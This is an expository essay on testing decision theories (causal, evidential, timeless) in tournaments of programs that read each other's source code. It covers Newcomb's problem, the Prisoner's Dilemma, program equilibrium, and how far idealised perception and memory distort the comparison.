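# Why decision theories are tested in tournaments of computer programs: idealisation, perception and memory

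## Decision theories and the rules of the program tournament

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns the option the agent should choose. A chess program is a small example, since it takes a position and returns a move that serves the goal of winning. Philosophers have proposed several general rules of this kind. The main ones agree about most everyday choices but disagree when someone else can predict what the agent will do. A program tournament is one way to compare the theories in such cases. Each theory is written as a computer program, and pairs of programs play one-shot games (games played only once) in which each program can read the other's code.

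Patrick LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal, described such a tournament in *Decision Theories*, a 2012 series of posts on the discussion site Less Wrong. He wanted an artificial setting because the real world adds complications that have little to do with choice itself. For example, nobody can be sure that their perception and memory match reality. In his tournament, the programs see each other's code perfectly and remember nothing from one round to the next. Agents outside the tournament misread their situations and forget things, so its value depends on how many of its lessons still hold for such agents.

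### What the theories disagree about

Most decision theories rate an option by its expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He is wrong because studying makes passing more likely. Nobody disputes this, but decision theories disagree about what "if the agent takes that option" means when an act and a state of the world tend to go together without the act causing the state.

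Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Write u(A, S) for the utility of doing A when the world is in state S. The evidential value of A, summed over the possible states, is

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A, S).

This rates an option by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by what choosing it would cause, and holds fixed whatever the choice cannot affect:

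U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would hold) × u(A, S).

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in these terms in 1978. The two formulas give the same answer whenever an act is evidence only for what it causes. They can differ when an act is evidence for something it doesn't influence, just as heads on the first toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence for heads on the second but has no influence on it.

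In Newcomb's problem, this gap affects how much money an agent receives. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is reliable.

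Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. An evidential agent values the opaque box alone at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and both boxes at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so it takes one box. It would make the same choice with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

A causal agent reasons that the money is already in the box or isn't, so its choice can't change q, its probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. An option that does better in every state is called dominant, so the causal agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

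Timeless decision theory (TDT), from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), is a third answer. A TDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky keeps the causal theorist's diagrams of what influences what, but adds the output of the abstract computation the agent carries out. The agent's act depends on that output, and so does the forecast of a predictor who has worked through the computation. If the predictor is perfect, the agent compares getting $1,000,000 when both the act and the forecast are "one box" with getting $1,000 when both are "two boxes", and so takes one box.

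The second standard problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, although writers often credit it to Tucker, who had presented the game in a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Two people work on a joint project and want somewhat different things from it. Each can cooperate, by holding back for the partner's sake, or defect, by advancing their own aim a little and setting the partner's back a lot. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

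| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| Defect | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Let q now be the probability that the other player cooperates. If the agent's choice has no bearing on q, cooperating is worth 10 + 40q and defecting is worth 30 + 40q, which is 20 more whatever q is. All three theories therefore recommend defecting against a stranger whose thinking is unrelated to the agent's.

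If the other player is a psychological twin, who thinks the way the agent does, nothing changes for the causal agent, because its choice can't affect the twin in the other room. The evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. If the two choices match with probability r, cooperating has an expected value of 10 + 40r and defecting 70 − 40r, so it cooperates when r exceeds 0.75. The timeless agent, facing an exact copy of itself, compares 50 each if both cooperate with 30 each if both defect, and cooperates. Gibbard and Harper, and separately David Lewis, pointed out that a dilemma with a twin is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's move in place of the opaque box.

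TDT and EDT have looked alike so far, but they differ in a medical case. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 percent of people who don't. A second study then finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, and that gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers die against 99 percent of abstainers; among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum is still strong evidence of carrying the gene, so an evidential agent abstains, at least on the simple reading of the theory. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has this bad news, so chewing adds none, though the same defence is supposed to lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Causal and timeless agents chew. TDT treats the gene as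 fixed because the gene neither runs nor predicts anybody's decision procedure.

| | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a stranger | Dilemma with a copy | Gum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | defect | chew |
| EDT | one box | defect | cooperate | abstain |
| TDT | one box | defect | cooperate | chew |

One-boxers win more money than two-boxers, but causal theorists deny that this makes one-boxing rational. They reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent who took one box and found a million in it would still have done better by taking both. Many of them accept, however, that before the prediction it makes causal sense to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because that disposition causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Someone writing a program for a tournament is in that earlier position, so a causal theorist could consistently submit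 a one-boxing program while still thinking that the act of taking one box is a mistake at the moment of choice.

### Equilibrium, source code and kinds of error

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player would do better by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperating falls from 30 to 10. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defecting rises from 50 to 70. Strategies can also be mixed, meaning that the player randomises. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape at random a third of the time.

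Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't exploit a predictable opponent. A player who can work out that an opponent always throws Rock should throw Paper every time. In a program tournament, a player can try to work this out from the opponent's source code, the text of the program as its programmer wrote it.

Real players go wrong in ways that neither definition allows for. A perception error occurs when an agent misperceives the situation or the other player's move or code, for example by seeing a defection where there was cooperation or misreading a line of the other player's program. An implementation error occurs when an agent makes a move other than the one it chose, as when it decides to take one box but picks up both. An agent with imperfect recall loses information it once had, which can include whether it has already faced the same choice. All three can produce the same bad result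 in a game, but they arise at different points, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### The rules of the 2012 tournament

LaVictoire asks the reader to imagine a programmer who submits one program to a contest with spectacular prizes. The program will meet other programs one at a time in a series of games, and the programmer doesn't know in advance which games. These are the rules:

- The two programs in a game choose separately, neither seeing the other's move before making its own.
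- The payoff to each programmer depends only on the outputs of the two programs, so that a payoff table like the one above describes the whole game.
- Each program has access to the source code of both programs and of the game they are playing.
- Each program has its own independent source of randomness and may use mixed strategies.
- Programs carry no memories from round to round.
- Programs cannot modify their own source code at any stage.
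- Besides the entries of other competitors, the field contains test programs, such as one that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma or one that plays Newcomb's predictor.
- The field may also contain exact copies of the programmer's own entry. The program cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, and the programmer collects only what the original wins.

There are enough prizes for everyone, so the programmer's aim is to win as much as possible rather than to beat the opponent. Because there are so many games, the programmer should maximise the expected payoff per round.

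*Decision Theories* turns Newcomb's problem into a two-player game, each player with its own payoff, by rewarding the predictor when its prediction matches the other program's decision. The predictor then needs no special powers, because it has the same access to code as every other program.

Even with the code, a program can't always work out its opponent's move. Each program needs what LaVictoire calls an inference module, a component that tries to deduce what another program, or the whole game, will output. A good one returns either a correct answer or "unknown", and it must sometimes return "unknown" because no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. The tournament rules out misperception, but it leaves this kind of ignorance in place, along with a program's ignorance of whether it is the original or a copy. It also rules out implementation errors, since a program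 may randomise if its author wrote it that way, but its output is always its move.

### Programs as players before 2012

The idea of letting programs stand in for players predates the dispute about TDT. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod ran contests in which programs met repeatedly and remembered each other's past moves. J. V. Howard wanted something similar for the prisoner's dilemma played once. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) starts from an argument that Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966, without pressing it hard. If both players are fully rational and know the same things, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The choice is then between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each should cooperate. Howard found the argument strange and thought it would become clearer with computer programs in place of rational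 people.

Howard's tournament was imaginary, as was LaVictoire's later one. Several copies of each program enter, and each copy meets every other exactly once. The players cannot recognise an individual they have met before, but they receive the opponent's program as data and so can recognise its type. Howard took this idea from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

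An obvious entry would simulate the opponent and respond to whatever it was about to do, but if the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes. Howard's own entry, MIRROR, avoids this problem by comparing programs instead of predicting moves. It cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five MIRRORs compete in a field with five programs that always defect, and each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

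A program can recognise a copy of itself if it is written in two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The instructions compare the first half of the opponent's text with the quotation, then check that the second half is the quotation again. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would in turn have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard printed a working version in BASIC. While his paper was going to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished article of 1984.

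Memory already caused a problem in this design, because Howard allowed programs to store the results of earlier games but counted stored data as part of the program. Two MIRRORs with different histories would no longer be identical, so they would defect on each other. He solved this by comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which works as long as that subroutine never consults the records. Howard also found Newcomb's problem in his tournament. A program on a fast computer could calculate a slower program's move and play the same one, and against such an opponent the slower program does best to cooperate.

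Sixteen years later, *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the economic side of the idea its standard form. It starts from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Each player submits a program that can refer to the text of all the submitted programs. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the resulting moves need not be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

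The example is MIRROR under another name. It cooperates if the two programs have identical text and defects otherwise. Two copies of it form an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, both players get 50. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs only in its spacing, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the deviator gets at most 30.

Tennenholtz then generalised this to any finite game. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Any combination of strategies, including mixed ones, that gives every player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Each program plays its part if all the texts match, and if one player has deviated, the other programs hold that player to the threat point. In the dilemma above, the threat point is 30 for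 each player, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit a program under which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four, for average payoffs of 40 and 55. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in a one-shot game, but it also allows many other outcomes, including lopsided bargains, and gives no reason to expect one over another.

These equilibria are fragile in practice. Howard had noticed that adding a few spaces to one copy of the program makes the two copies defect on each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that an irrelevant comment in the code would have the same effect, as would writing one program in Python and the other in C++. Tennenholtz's programs were also very simple, with no loops, which guarantees that they halt. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and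 Discounted Computation Time* (2009) allowed programs of any kind and kept them from running indefinitely by reducing a player's payoff the longer its program ran, but Critch considers the resulting equilibria similarly fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for sturdier equilibria in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which studies programs that run their opponents' code and so give the same treatment to opponents that act the same way, however they are written.

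LaVictoire's posts, which appeared in the spring of 2012, used much the same set-up for a different purpose. Howard and Tennenholtz had asked which outcomes programs could sustain in a given game. LaVictoire wanted to know which general rule for choosing, written as code, would do well in games and against opponents its author had not seen. A program that cooperates when it recognises an exact copy of itself does not meet this goal, because its rule doesn't help when the game changes or when the copy's code contains an extra comment. LaVictoire therefore tries to turn CDT, TDT and several related theories into explicit programs, beginning with a naive one that tries to prove what payoff each of its options would bring and then picks the best.

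## Reasons for leaving out errors of perception and memory, and objections

Comparing two decision theories requires a setting in which only the theories could explain a difference in results. An agent can end up with little money because it chose badly or because of an error of perception, memory or implementation, and one can't tell which from the payoff alone. LaVictoire's *Decision Theories* therefore removes the other sources of bad results, and most of the rules of his tournament serve this purpose.

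### What each omission keeps out of the results

Misreading the opponent would make a good theory look bad. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, two copies of a timeless program that recognise each other get 50 each, and two copies of a causal program get 30 each, so the theories account for the whole difference of 20. Now suppose each timeless program has a faulty code reader that mistakes the copy for an unrelated stranger half the time. The program then defects, as its theory recommends against strangers. If the two readers fail independently and the programs don't know about the fault, the four combinations of moves are equally likely, and the average payoff drops to (50 + 10 + 70 + 30) / 4 = 40. If the readers fail every time, it drops to 30, the same as for the causal programs. Anyone who saw only the scores would then think the theories equally good, although the timeless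 programs defected only because they didn't recognise their copies.

A program could also misread the game. If it mistook the Prisoner's Dilemma for one in which cooperating always gives the highest payoff, it would cooperate for a reason unrelated to its theory. The tournament programs have the game's code, so they can work out each payoff by substituting a pair of moves into it. They don't have to guess the opponent's goal either, because LaVictoire stipulates that each program aims at its own programmer's expected payout. Without that rule, a failed prediction might reflect a wrong guess about the opponent's goal rather than a weakness in the theory.

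Implementation errors can change what a theory recommends, as well as lower an agent's payoff. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. An evidential agent would reason that if it takes the best action, radiation has probably damaged it, and it would then pay a lot to have itself reset. It may therefore rate the best action below the poor one. In a contest with such errors, cooperating could be evidence that the program's own hardware was faulty, and it would be hard to tell whether the program's choice reflected a bad theory or a reasonable concern about its hardware.

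The ban on self-modification ensures that each program keeps using the decision theory it was entered to represent. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would sometimes rewrite itself to stop using it, for reasons explained below. If LaVictoire had allowed this, a program entered as an example of CDT might not have been one by the second round. His rules about prizes exclude two other explanations for a program's choices. A program might turn down a good gamble because it valued each extra dollar less than the last, or hurt an opponent at its own expense to finish first. Neither approach helps when there are many games and plenty of prizes.

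### Perfect perception but no memory

LaVictoire assumes perfect perception but no memory, whereas decision theorists usually assume that both are perfect. The ideal agent in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* revises its beliefs only by conditionalising. Its new probability for a claim is its old probability for that claim given the evidence it has just received. Once such an agent becomes certain of something, such as what it had for dinner on a particular day, it stays certain for the rest of its life.

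According to the tournament's rules, abolishing memory makes the analysis much simpler, and makes the result more impressive if some programs turn out to be impossible to exploit and still cooperate with each other. When a reader complained that having no memory was "a big hole", LaVictoire replied that the setting was meant to be artificial, and that the lack of memory focuses attention on what programs can do without it.

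The second reason is that memory would make cooperation harder to explain. In a series of games, if the opponent remembers today's move, defecting today may cause it to defect tomorrow, so even a causal agent has a reason to cooperate. If programs with memories cooperated, one couldn't tell whether they did so because of what they deduced from each other's code or because they expected retaliation. Without memory, retaliation is impossible, which leaves only the first explanation.

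LaVictoire could leave memory out of the model, but he needed perception. Without it, the programs would have had no information about each other. All three theories recommend defecting against an unknown opponent, so the contest would have been useless.

The reader who complained about memory also thought that without it a program could not infer how its opponent behaves. He found it easier to imagine uses for a contest in which players work out each other's code from a history of moves. LaVictoire answered that a program may still try to deduce what its opponent would have done against somebody else. So in principle, the code contains everything that a record of past games would, and more. In practice, an inference module sometimes returns "unknown", and a record of a hundred past moves, which LaVictoire ruled out, could then be very useful.

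The tournament doesn't test the effects of forgetting, even though its programs have no memory between rounds. An agent with imperfect recall has lost information that bears on its current choice, whereas a tournament program never had any information about earlier rounds and doesn't need any, because each game is complete in itself. The results therefore don't show how much harm forgetting does or which theory works best for agents that forget.

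### Four ways to justify a false assumption

Scientists often knowingly put false assumptions into their models. Philosophers have described several reasons for doing so, which imply different tests of whether a model has succeeded.

Galileo studied moving bodies as if there were no friction or air resistance. Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) describes how scientists simplify a problem until they can solve it and then restore the complications. The assumption of perfect perception fits this account well. Soares and Fallenstein restore a little uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent only 90 percent of the time, cooperating still does better, with an average of 1.8 against 1.2. Assuming a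 perfect copy is therefore harmless here, at least for anyone who accepts that the agent should reason from the match between the two moves.

The absence of memory fits McMullin's account less well, because memory can't be added later as a correction. It turns a series of separate games into one long game with its own strategies and equilibria, whereas a small chance of misreading the opponent changes the expected payoffs only slightly.

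In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg describes another kind of idealisation, in which the modeller builds a minimal model containing only the factors that make the difference to some phenomenon, with no plan to put the others back. LaVictoire's second reason for abolishing memory supports this kind of idealisation. If programs cooperate in a single game with no memory, then memory isn't necessary for cooperation, and the argument doesn't need a richer model. This shows that code reading can be enough under the right conditions, but not that anything like it explains the cooperation we see around us, which may well depend on memory.

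Robert Sugden argues in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that an economic model is an imaginary world, and that we learn from it when it seems like a world that could be real. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which households that want only a few neighbours of their own kind end up in segregated districts. It's easy to believe that the same process could happen in a real city. By this standard, the value of the tournament depends on whether its players represent people or software. It isn't very credible as a world of people, because they can't read each other's minds line by line, but two programs might really be able to read each other's code.

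In *Idealisations in Normative Models* (2013), Mark Colyvan argues that many supposed norms of rationality in logic, epistemology and decision theory are really simplifications that make the theorist's work easier, like a physicist's assumption that a fluid can't be compressed. Perfect perception isn't a norm of rationality, even though an agent should get its situation right if it can. A person with poor eyesight isn't irrational, and neither is a program whose opponent has hidden its code. Lacking a memory isn't a norm either, because nobody thinks that a rational agent ought to have no past. LaVictoire therefore can't defend these two assumptions by saying that ideal agents have perfect perception and no memory, and has to show that the assumptions don't distort the comparison.

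### Testing a theory of how one ought to choose

The fact that people misperceive and forget isn't by itself an objection to the tournament. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, a decision theory may be used to help an agent decide, to set the standard by which we judge an act rational, or to explain and predict what people do. Only the last use fails directly when people behave differently from the model.

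*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example that separates these uses. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic that you already accept, so an ideal agent would give it at once. Hardly anybody could do this, so the model is wrong as a description of people, but it still holds as a standard because giving the answer was the best thing you could have done in those ten seconds.

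An economist who wants to predict umbrella sales can ignore rare situations, but a theory that claims to identify the right option in every situation has a problem if it picks a worse option in even one. This is why philosophers take Newcomb's problem seriously even though the predictor it describes does not exist. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar answer to the objection that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves. They want a formal account of what it means for a decision to be the best one available, and extreme cases help to test whether an account is correct.

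Soares and Fallenstein also have a practical reason to start with the ideal. They want to be confident that very capable AI systems will decide well in situations their programmers never imagined, and good behaviour in tests isn't enough to give them that confidence. No computer could run the procedure they are looking for, since it would have to consider everything. But they argue that someone who can't say what the best decision would be, even in theory, is probably not ready to build a practical approximation.

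Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, accepts only part of this reasoning. He regards the standard Bayesian theory as essentially right for "unbounded" agents, who are logically omniscient and have definite views about everything relevant. But he thinks that we are rarely in that position, and that nothing requires us to be. It would be odd to call someone irrational for having no opinion about a possibility that had never occurred to them. In his view, limited agents need a theory of how they should choose given their limits, which psychologists' descriptions of how people actually decide don't supply.

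Bradley's point matters for the tournament because advice that suits a perfect agent can harm an imperfect one. "Cooperate with your copies" is good advice for a program that never misidentifies a copy. If the program sometimes mistakes a defector for a copy, it gets 10 in those games when it could have had 30. Whether the advice is still worth following depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs.

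Thoma discusses a test by the philosopher James Joyce that could settle when a simplification is acceptable. Real decisions involve far more detail than anyone can consider, so people solve a "small world" version of them. Joyce holds that this is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the full problem would have the same solution. The tournament is also a small world. By Joyce's test, a conclusion such as "TDT does better than CDT" carries over to real agents only if there is good reason to think the two theories would finish in the same order once errors and memories are included. Thoma adds that an agent might accept a solution it expects to be slightly wrong if finding a better one would take too much time or effort. That is reasonable for someone in a hurry, but less so for a theorist trying to find out which theory is right.

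### Whether code access changes the game

Some readers of the 2012 posts objected to the setting itself. One argued that programs with access to each other's code are playing what he called a "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma", which only looks like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a properly defined game, he thought, a player's decision process lies outside the game, and the other player can observe it only indirectly. He proposed analysing the contest as a game between the programmers. Each programmer should assign probabilities to all the programs that theirs might meet, then submit the program with the highest expected payoff against that mixture.

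LaVictoire agreed that this is a different game, just as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma differs from a single one. But he replied that some real situations are closer to the version with code access than to the textbook version, such as a Cold War between two powers with spies in each other's governments. LaVictoire (2014) later presented code access as a convenient way to formalise the assumption that each agent can predict the other to some degree. This assumption is stronger than the one in Douglas Hofstadter's argument for what he called superrationality. Hofstadter thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar reasoning abilities, but many decision theorists dispute that this is enough.

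For some players, code access may be realistic as well as a stand-in for prediction. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities. The charity could publish the system's code, and other organisations could run it or write programs that respond to it. Oesterheld calls this quite a literal model of how such interactions could go. He also thinks institutions are partly transparent, since governments have constitutions and laws, and sometimes announce rules such as never negotiating with terrorists.

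A reader of *Decision Theories* suggested a similar use in climate policy. Two parliaments each pass a binding law that makes their country's emissions cuts depend on the other country's. Each law is in effect a program that can refer to the other. The reader reported a proof that, under certain assumptions, the stable outcomes of this arrangement are exactly the efficient ones that both countries prefer to making no cuts.

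These examples only partly support the setting, because many players prefer to hide their code. Oesterheld notes that trading firms have little reason to show competitors how their algorithms work, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Bidders in an auction don't publish how they decide what to bid, though the seller may publish the rule for choosing a winner. Published code may also differ from the code that runs. Another reader of *Decision Theories* mentioned Ken Thompson's demonstration that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. That reader was content to set such practical worries aside, but anyone applying the results has to deal with them, since a program that trusts false code has made a serious perception error.

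It is true that cooperation between programs in the tournament doesn't show that rational strangers should cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But LaVictoire's aim was to compare theories in cases where players can predict each other, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the game is still called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Opponents that punish a theory

The same reader also argued that no program can be best against every opponent. For any program D proposed as the best, another programmer can write an opponent that defects if it finds D's code and cooperates otherwise. With the payoffs of the previous section, D gets at most 30 against this opponent, while a crude program that always defects gets 70. A field full of such opponents would make D the worst entry.

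LaVictoire replied that such an opponent isn't designed to win. It cooperates with everyone except D, and gives up 20 points each time it does. He calls a problem fair if both programs are real attempts to maximise their own payoffs and those payoffs depend only on the moves. A program that rewards its opponents for being provably stupid doesn't meet this standard, so losing to it doesn't count against a theory.

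Fairness matters outside program tournaments too. Filan imagines a theory called "Caspar decision theory" and a very clever person who punches anyone who follows it and gives everyone else $1 million. Followers of the theory do badly, but their results don't measure how well they choose. Oesterheld thinks most people in the field agree that an agent's reward should depend on what it does and not on which theory it follows. He doubts that this condition is enough to make a problem fair, and neither he nor Filan fully defines a fair problem.

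The rule about payoffs does not exclude the punishing opponent. The payoffs in its games depend only on the two moves, as LaVictoire requires, even though the opponent's own move depends on D's code. Excluding this opponent therefore depends mostly on the requirement that opponents really try to win. One could instead let opponents examine only a program's behaviour. They could find out what it would do in any situation, real or imaginary, but not read how it reaches its answer. Newcomb's predictor could still operate under this rule, but Howard's MIRROR could not, because it treats two programs differently if one has an extra space in its code.

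It's also hard to say what counts as the same behaviour. Filan compares the program "if you are equal to me, cooperate, otherwise defect" with "if you are different from me, defect, otherwise cooperate". They respond differently to the same opponents, although they seem to express the same rule, because each cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own. Oesterheld says that he and his co-authors tried to handle such cases by defining the acceptable programs recursively, starting from simple ones.

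A harder case involves an opponent that is plainly trying to do well. Suppose that two players can share $10 if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. One player names its share and the other accepts or refuses. If a rock with "$9" painted on it takes the first player's place, a sensible responder might accept the remaining $1, because refusing can't change what is painted on rocks. It might refuse the same demand from a reasoning agent, because an agent that foresees the refusal will ask for less. A demand for $9 would then succeed for the rock but leave the agent with nothing. If fairness means that only the demand may affect the outcome, this game isn't fair, even though neither player is trying to punish a theory.

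One might then drop fairness and look for the theory that does best on average across the problems that agents will face. Punishing opponents would count for little because they are rare. This is close to the proposal for a game between programmers, and it has the same weakness. Someone has to estimate how likely each kind of opponent is, and two people with different estimates may rank the theories differently.

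### Which act to choose and which program to write

Philosophers usually ask which act is rational for an agent in a given situation, whereas the tournament tests which program one should submit before any situation has arisen. A causal decision theorist can object that knowing which program to submit doesn't settle which act is rational.

Causal theorists can give different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves, as the previous section explained. One contributor to an online discussion of program tournaments asked a few two-boxers what they would do if the predictor read a program they had written. They said they would write one that takes one box. These few informal answers are weak evidence of what two-boxers in general think, but they match what CDT recommends.

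Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the agent is its own programmer. A causal agent will face a copy of itself in their Prisoner's Dilemma, and it may rewrite its own code before it is copied. If it leaves the code alone, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with the copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the change. If the agent misses this chance and gets another after the copying, it treats the copy's behaviour as fixed, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting. The agent has the same goals on both occasions, and only the time of the decision differs.

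A causal theorist may see nothing wrong with this. A change to the code affects both players before the copying and only one afterwards, so it's natural that the advice should differ. Soares and Fallenstein reply with a case in which the difference costs the agent a great deal of money. A researcher has obtained the agent's original source code and can predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it, but will release it only when confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, and if the researcher expected it to rewrite itself and refuse, it would never face the virus. But a causal agent reasons that the prediction depends on its old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus is coming, paying $100 million is better than losing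 $150 million, so the agent doesn't commit itself to refusing. If the agent is certain that the blackmail will happen, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent that refuses.

A causal agent left to improve itself would therefore fix only some of its weaknesses. It would adopt a rule that does well against predictors who learn about it from then on, but it would still do badly against those who already had its old code. Entrants in LaVictoire's tournament don't have this problem, since they write their programs before any opponent has read them. A causal theorist and a timeless theorist can therefore agree about which program to submit, so high scores for TDT programs don't show that CDT is wrong about acts.

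Soares and Fallenstein want to replace the choice of acts with policy selection, in which an agent chooses a plan for what to do after each possible observation and then follows it. They point out that such an agent can still choose to respond to each observation separately, but an agent limited to responding that way can't follow every plan. Selecting policies can therefore only help, if the aim is to do well overall. The causal theorist can grant this and still deny that each step of the best plan is a rational act. In Thoma's terms, a theory may set the right standard for acts even though agents do better by following some other rule. People who reject CDT because of such cases think that following the right standard shouldn't leave agents worse off in them. No tournament could settle this dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether winning is evidence of rationality.

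In 2025 and 2026, part of the continuing dispute was about what a decision problem is. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the large box only for agents who would leave the small one behind even if they saw that the large one was empty. If you see an empty large box, an adviser who starts from that moment will tell you to take the $1,000 in the small box, because there is nothing else to gain. A designer will prefer an agent that would leave the $1,000, because such an agent always finds the large box full. One response is that the adviser and the designer answer separate questions and are both right. Those who favour the designer's view object that an agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't have one decision undermine the others. They also want any test case to specify how the agent came to be in it. The agent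 that would leave the $1,000 never sees the large box empty, so we can't fault it for a loss it never suffers.

The same requirement makes the gum example from the previous section look doubtful. A causal agent who knows that it follows CDT also knows that it will chew gum whether or not it carries the gene. For this agent, chewing is no evidence about the gene, so the statistics from the general population don't apply to it. We can put it into the example only by giving it false beliefs about itself. A designer therefore has a reason to set the example aside, because nobody builds false beliefs into an agent on purpose. But David Lewis, a founder of CDT, wanted a theory that could also advise people who are somewhat irrational, at least in what they know about themselves. So whether we may leave out errors of perception depends partly on whether decision theory is for designing agents or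 for advising existing people who make mistakes.

A suggestion by Schwarz may bring the two questions closer together. In functional decision theory, a successor to TDT by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent supposes that the mathematical function behind its choice has a different output from the one it really has. This is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13, and Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true or false without any change in mathematics. An agent that reasoned this way would think about its choice much as a programmer thinks about which program to submit.

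### Dividing the world into agents and everything else

In the tournament, each program's world is already divided into labelled pieces of code for the program itself, its opponent and the game. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, objected in a comment on the 2012 posts that the real world doesn't divide cleanly into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter". He thought that anyone who starts from such a division should at least admit that recognising oneself and other agents is a problem, and say how an agent might do it in principle.

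This objection concerns a part of perception more basic than reading an opponent's code correctly. An agent must first notice that there is an opponent and decide where it begins and ends. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that shows how unclear such boundaries can be. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to develop a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The resulting circuit instead used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A diagram that treated the circuit as separate from the room would not have shown how it worked.

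This problem arises in some form for every formal decision theory. Causal theorists draw the agent's act as a single node in a causal diagram, but a real machine's act results from many transistors. If some options take more computation than others, considering them could overheat the machine, and the single node leaves this out. Some theories require the agent to find copies of its own reasoning, so it must also recognise a copy written in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code.

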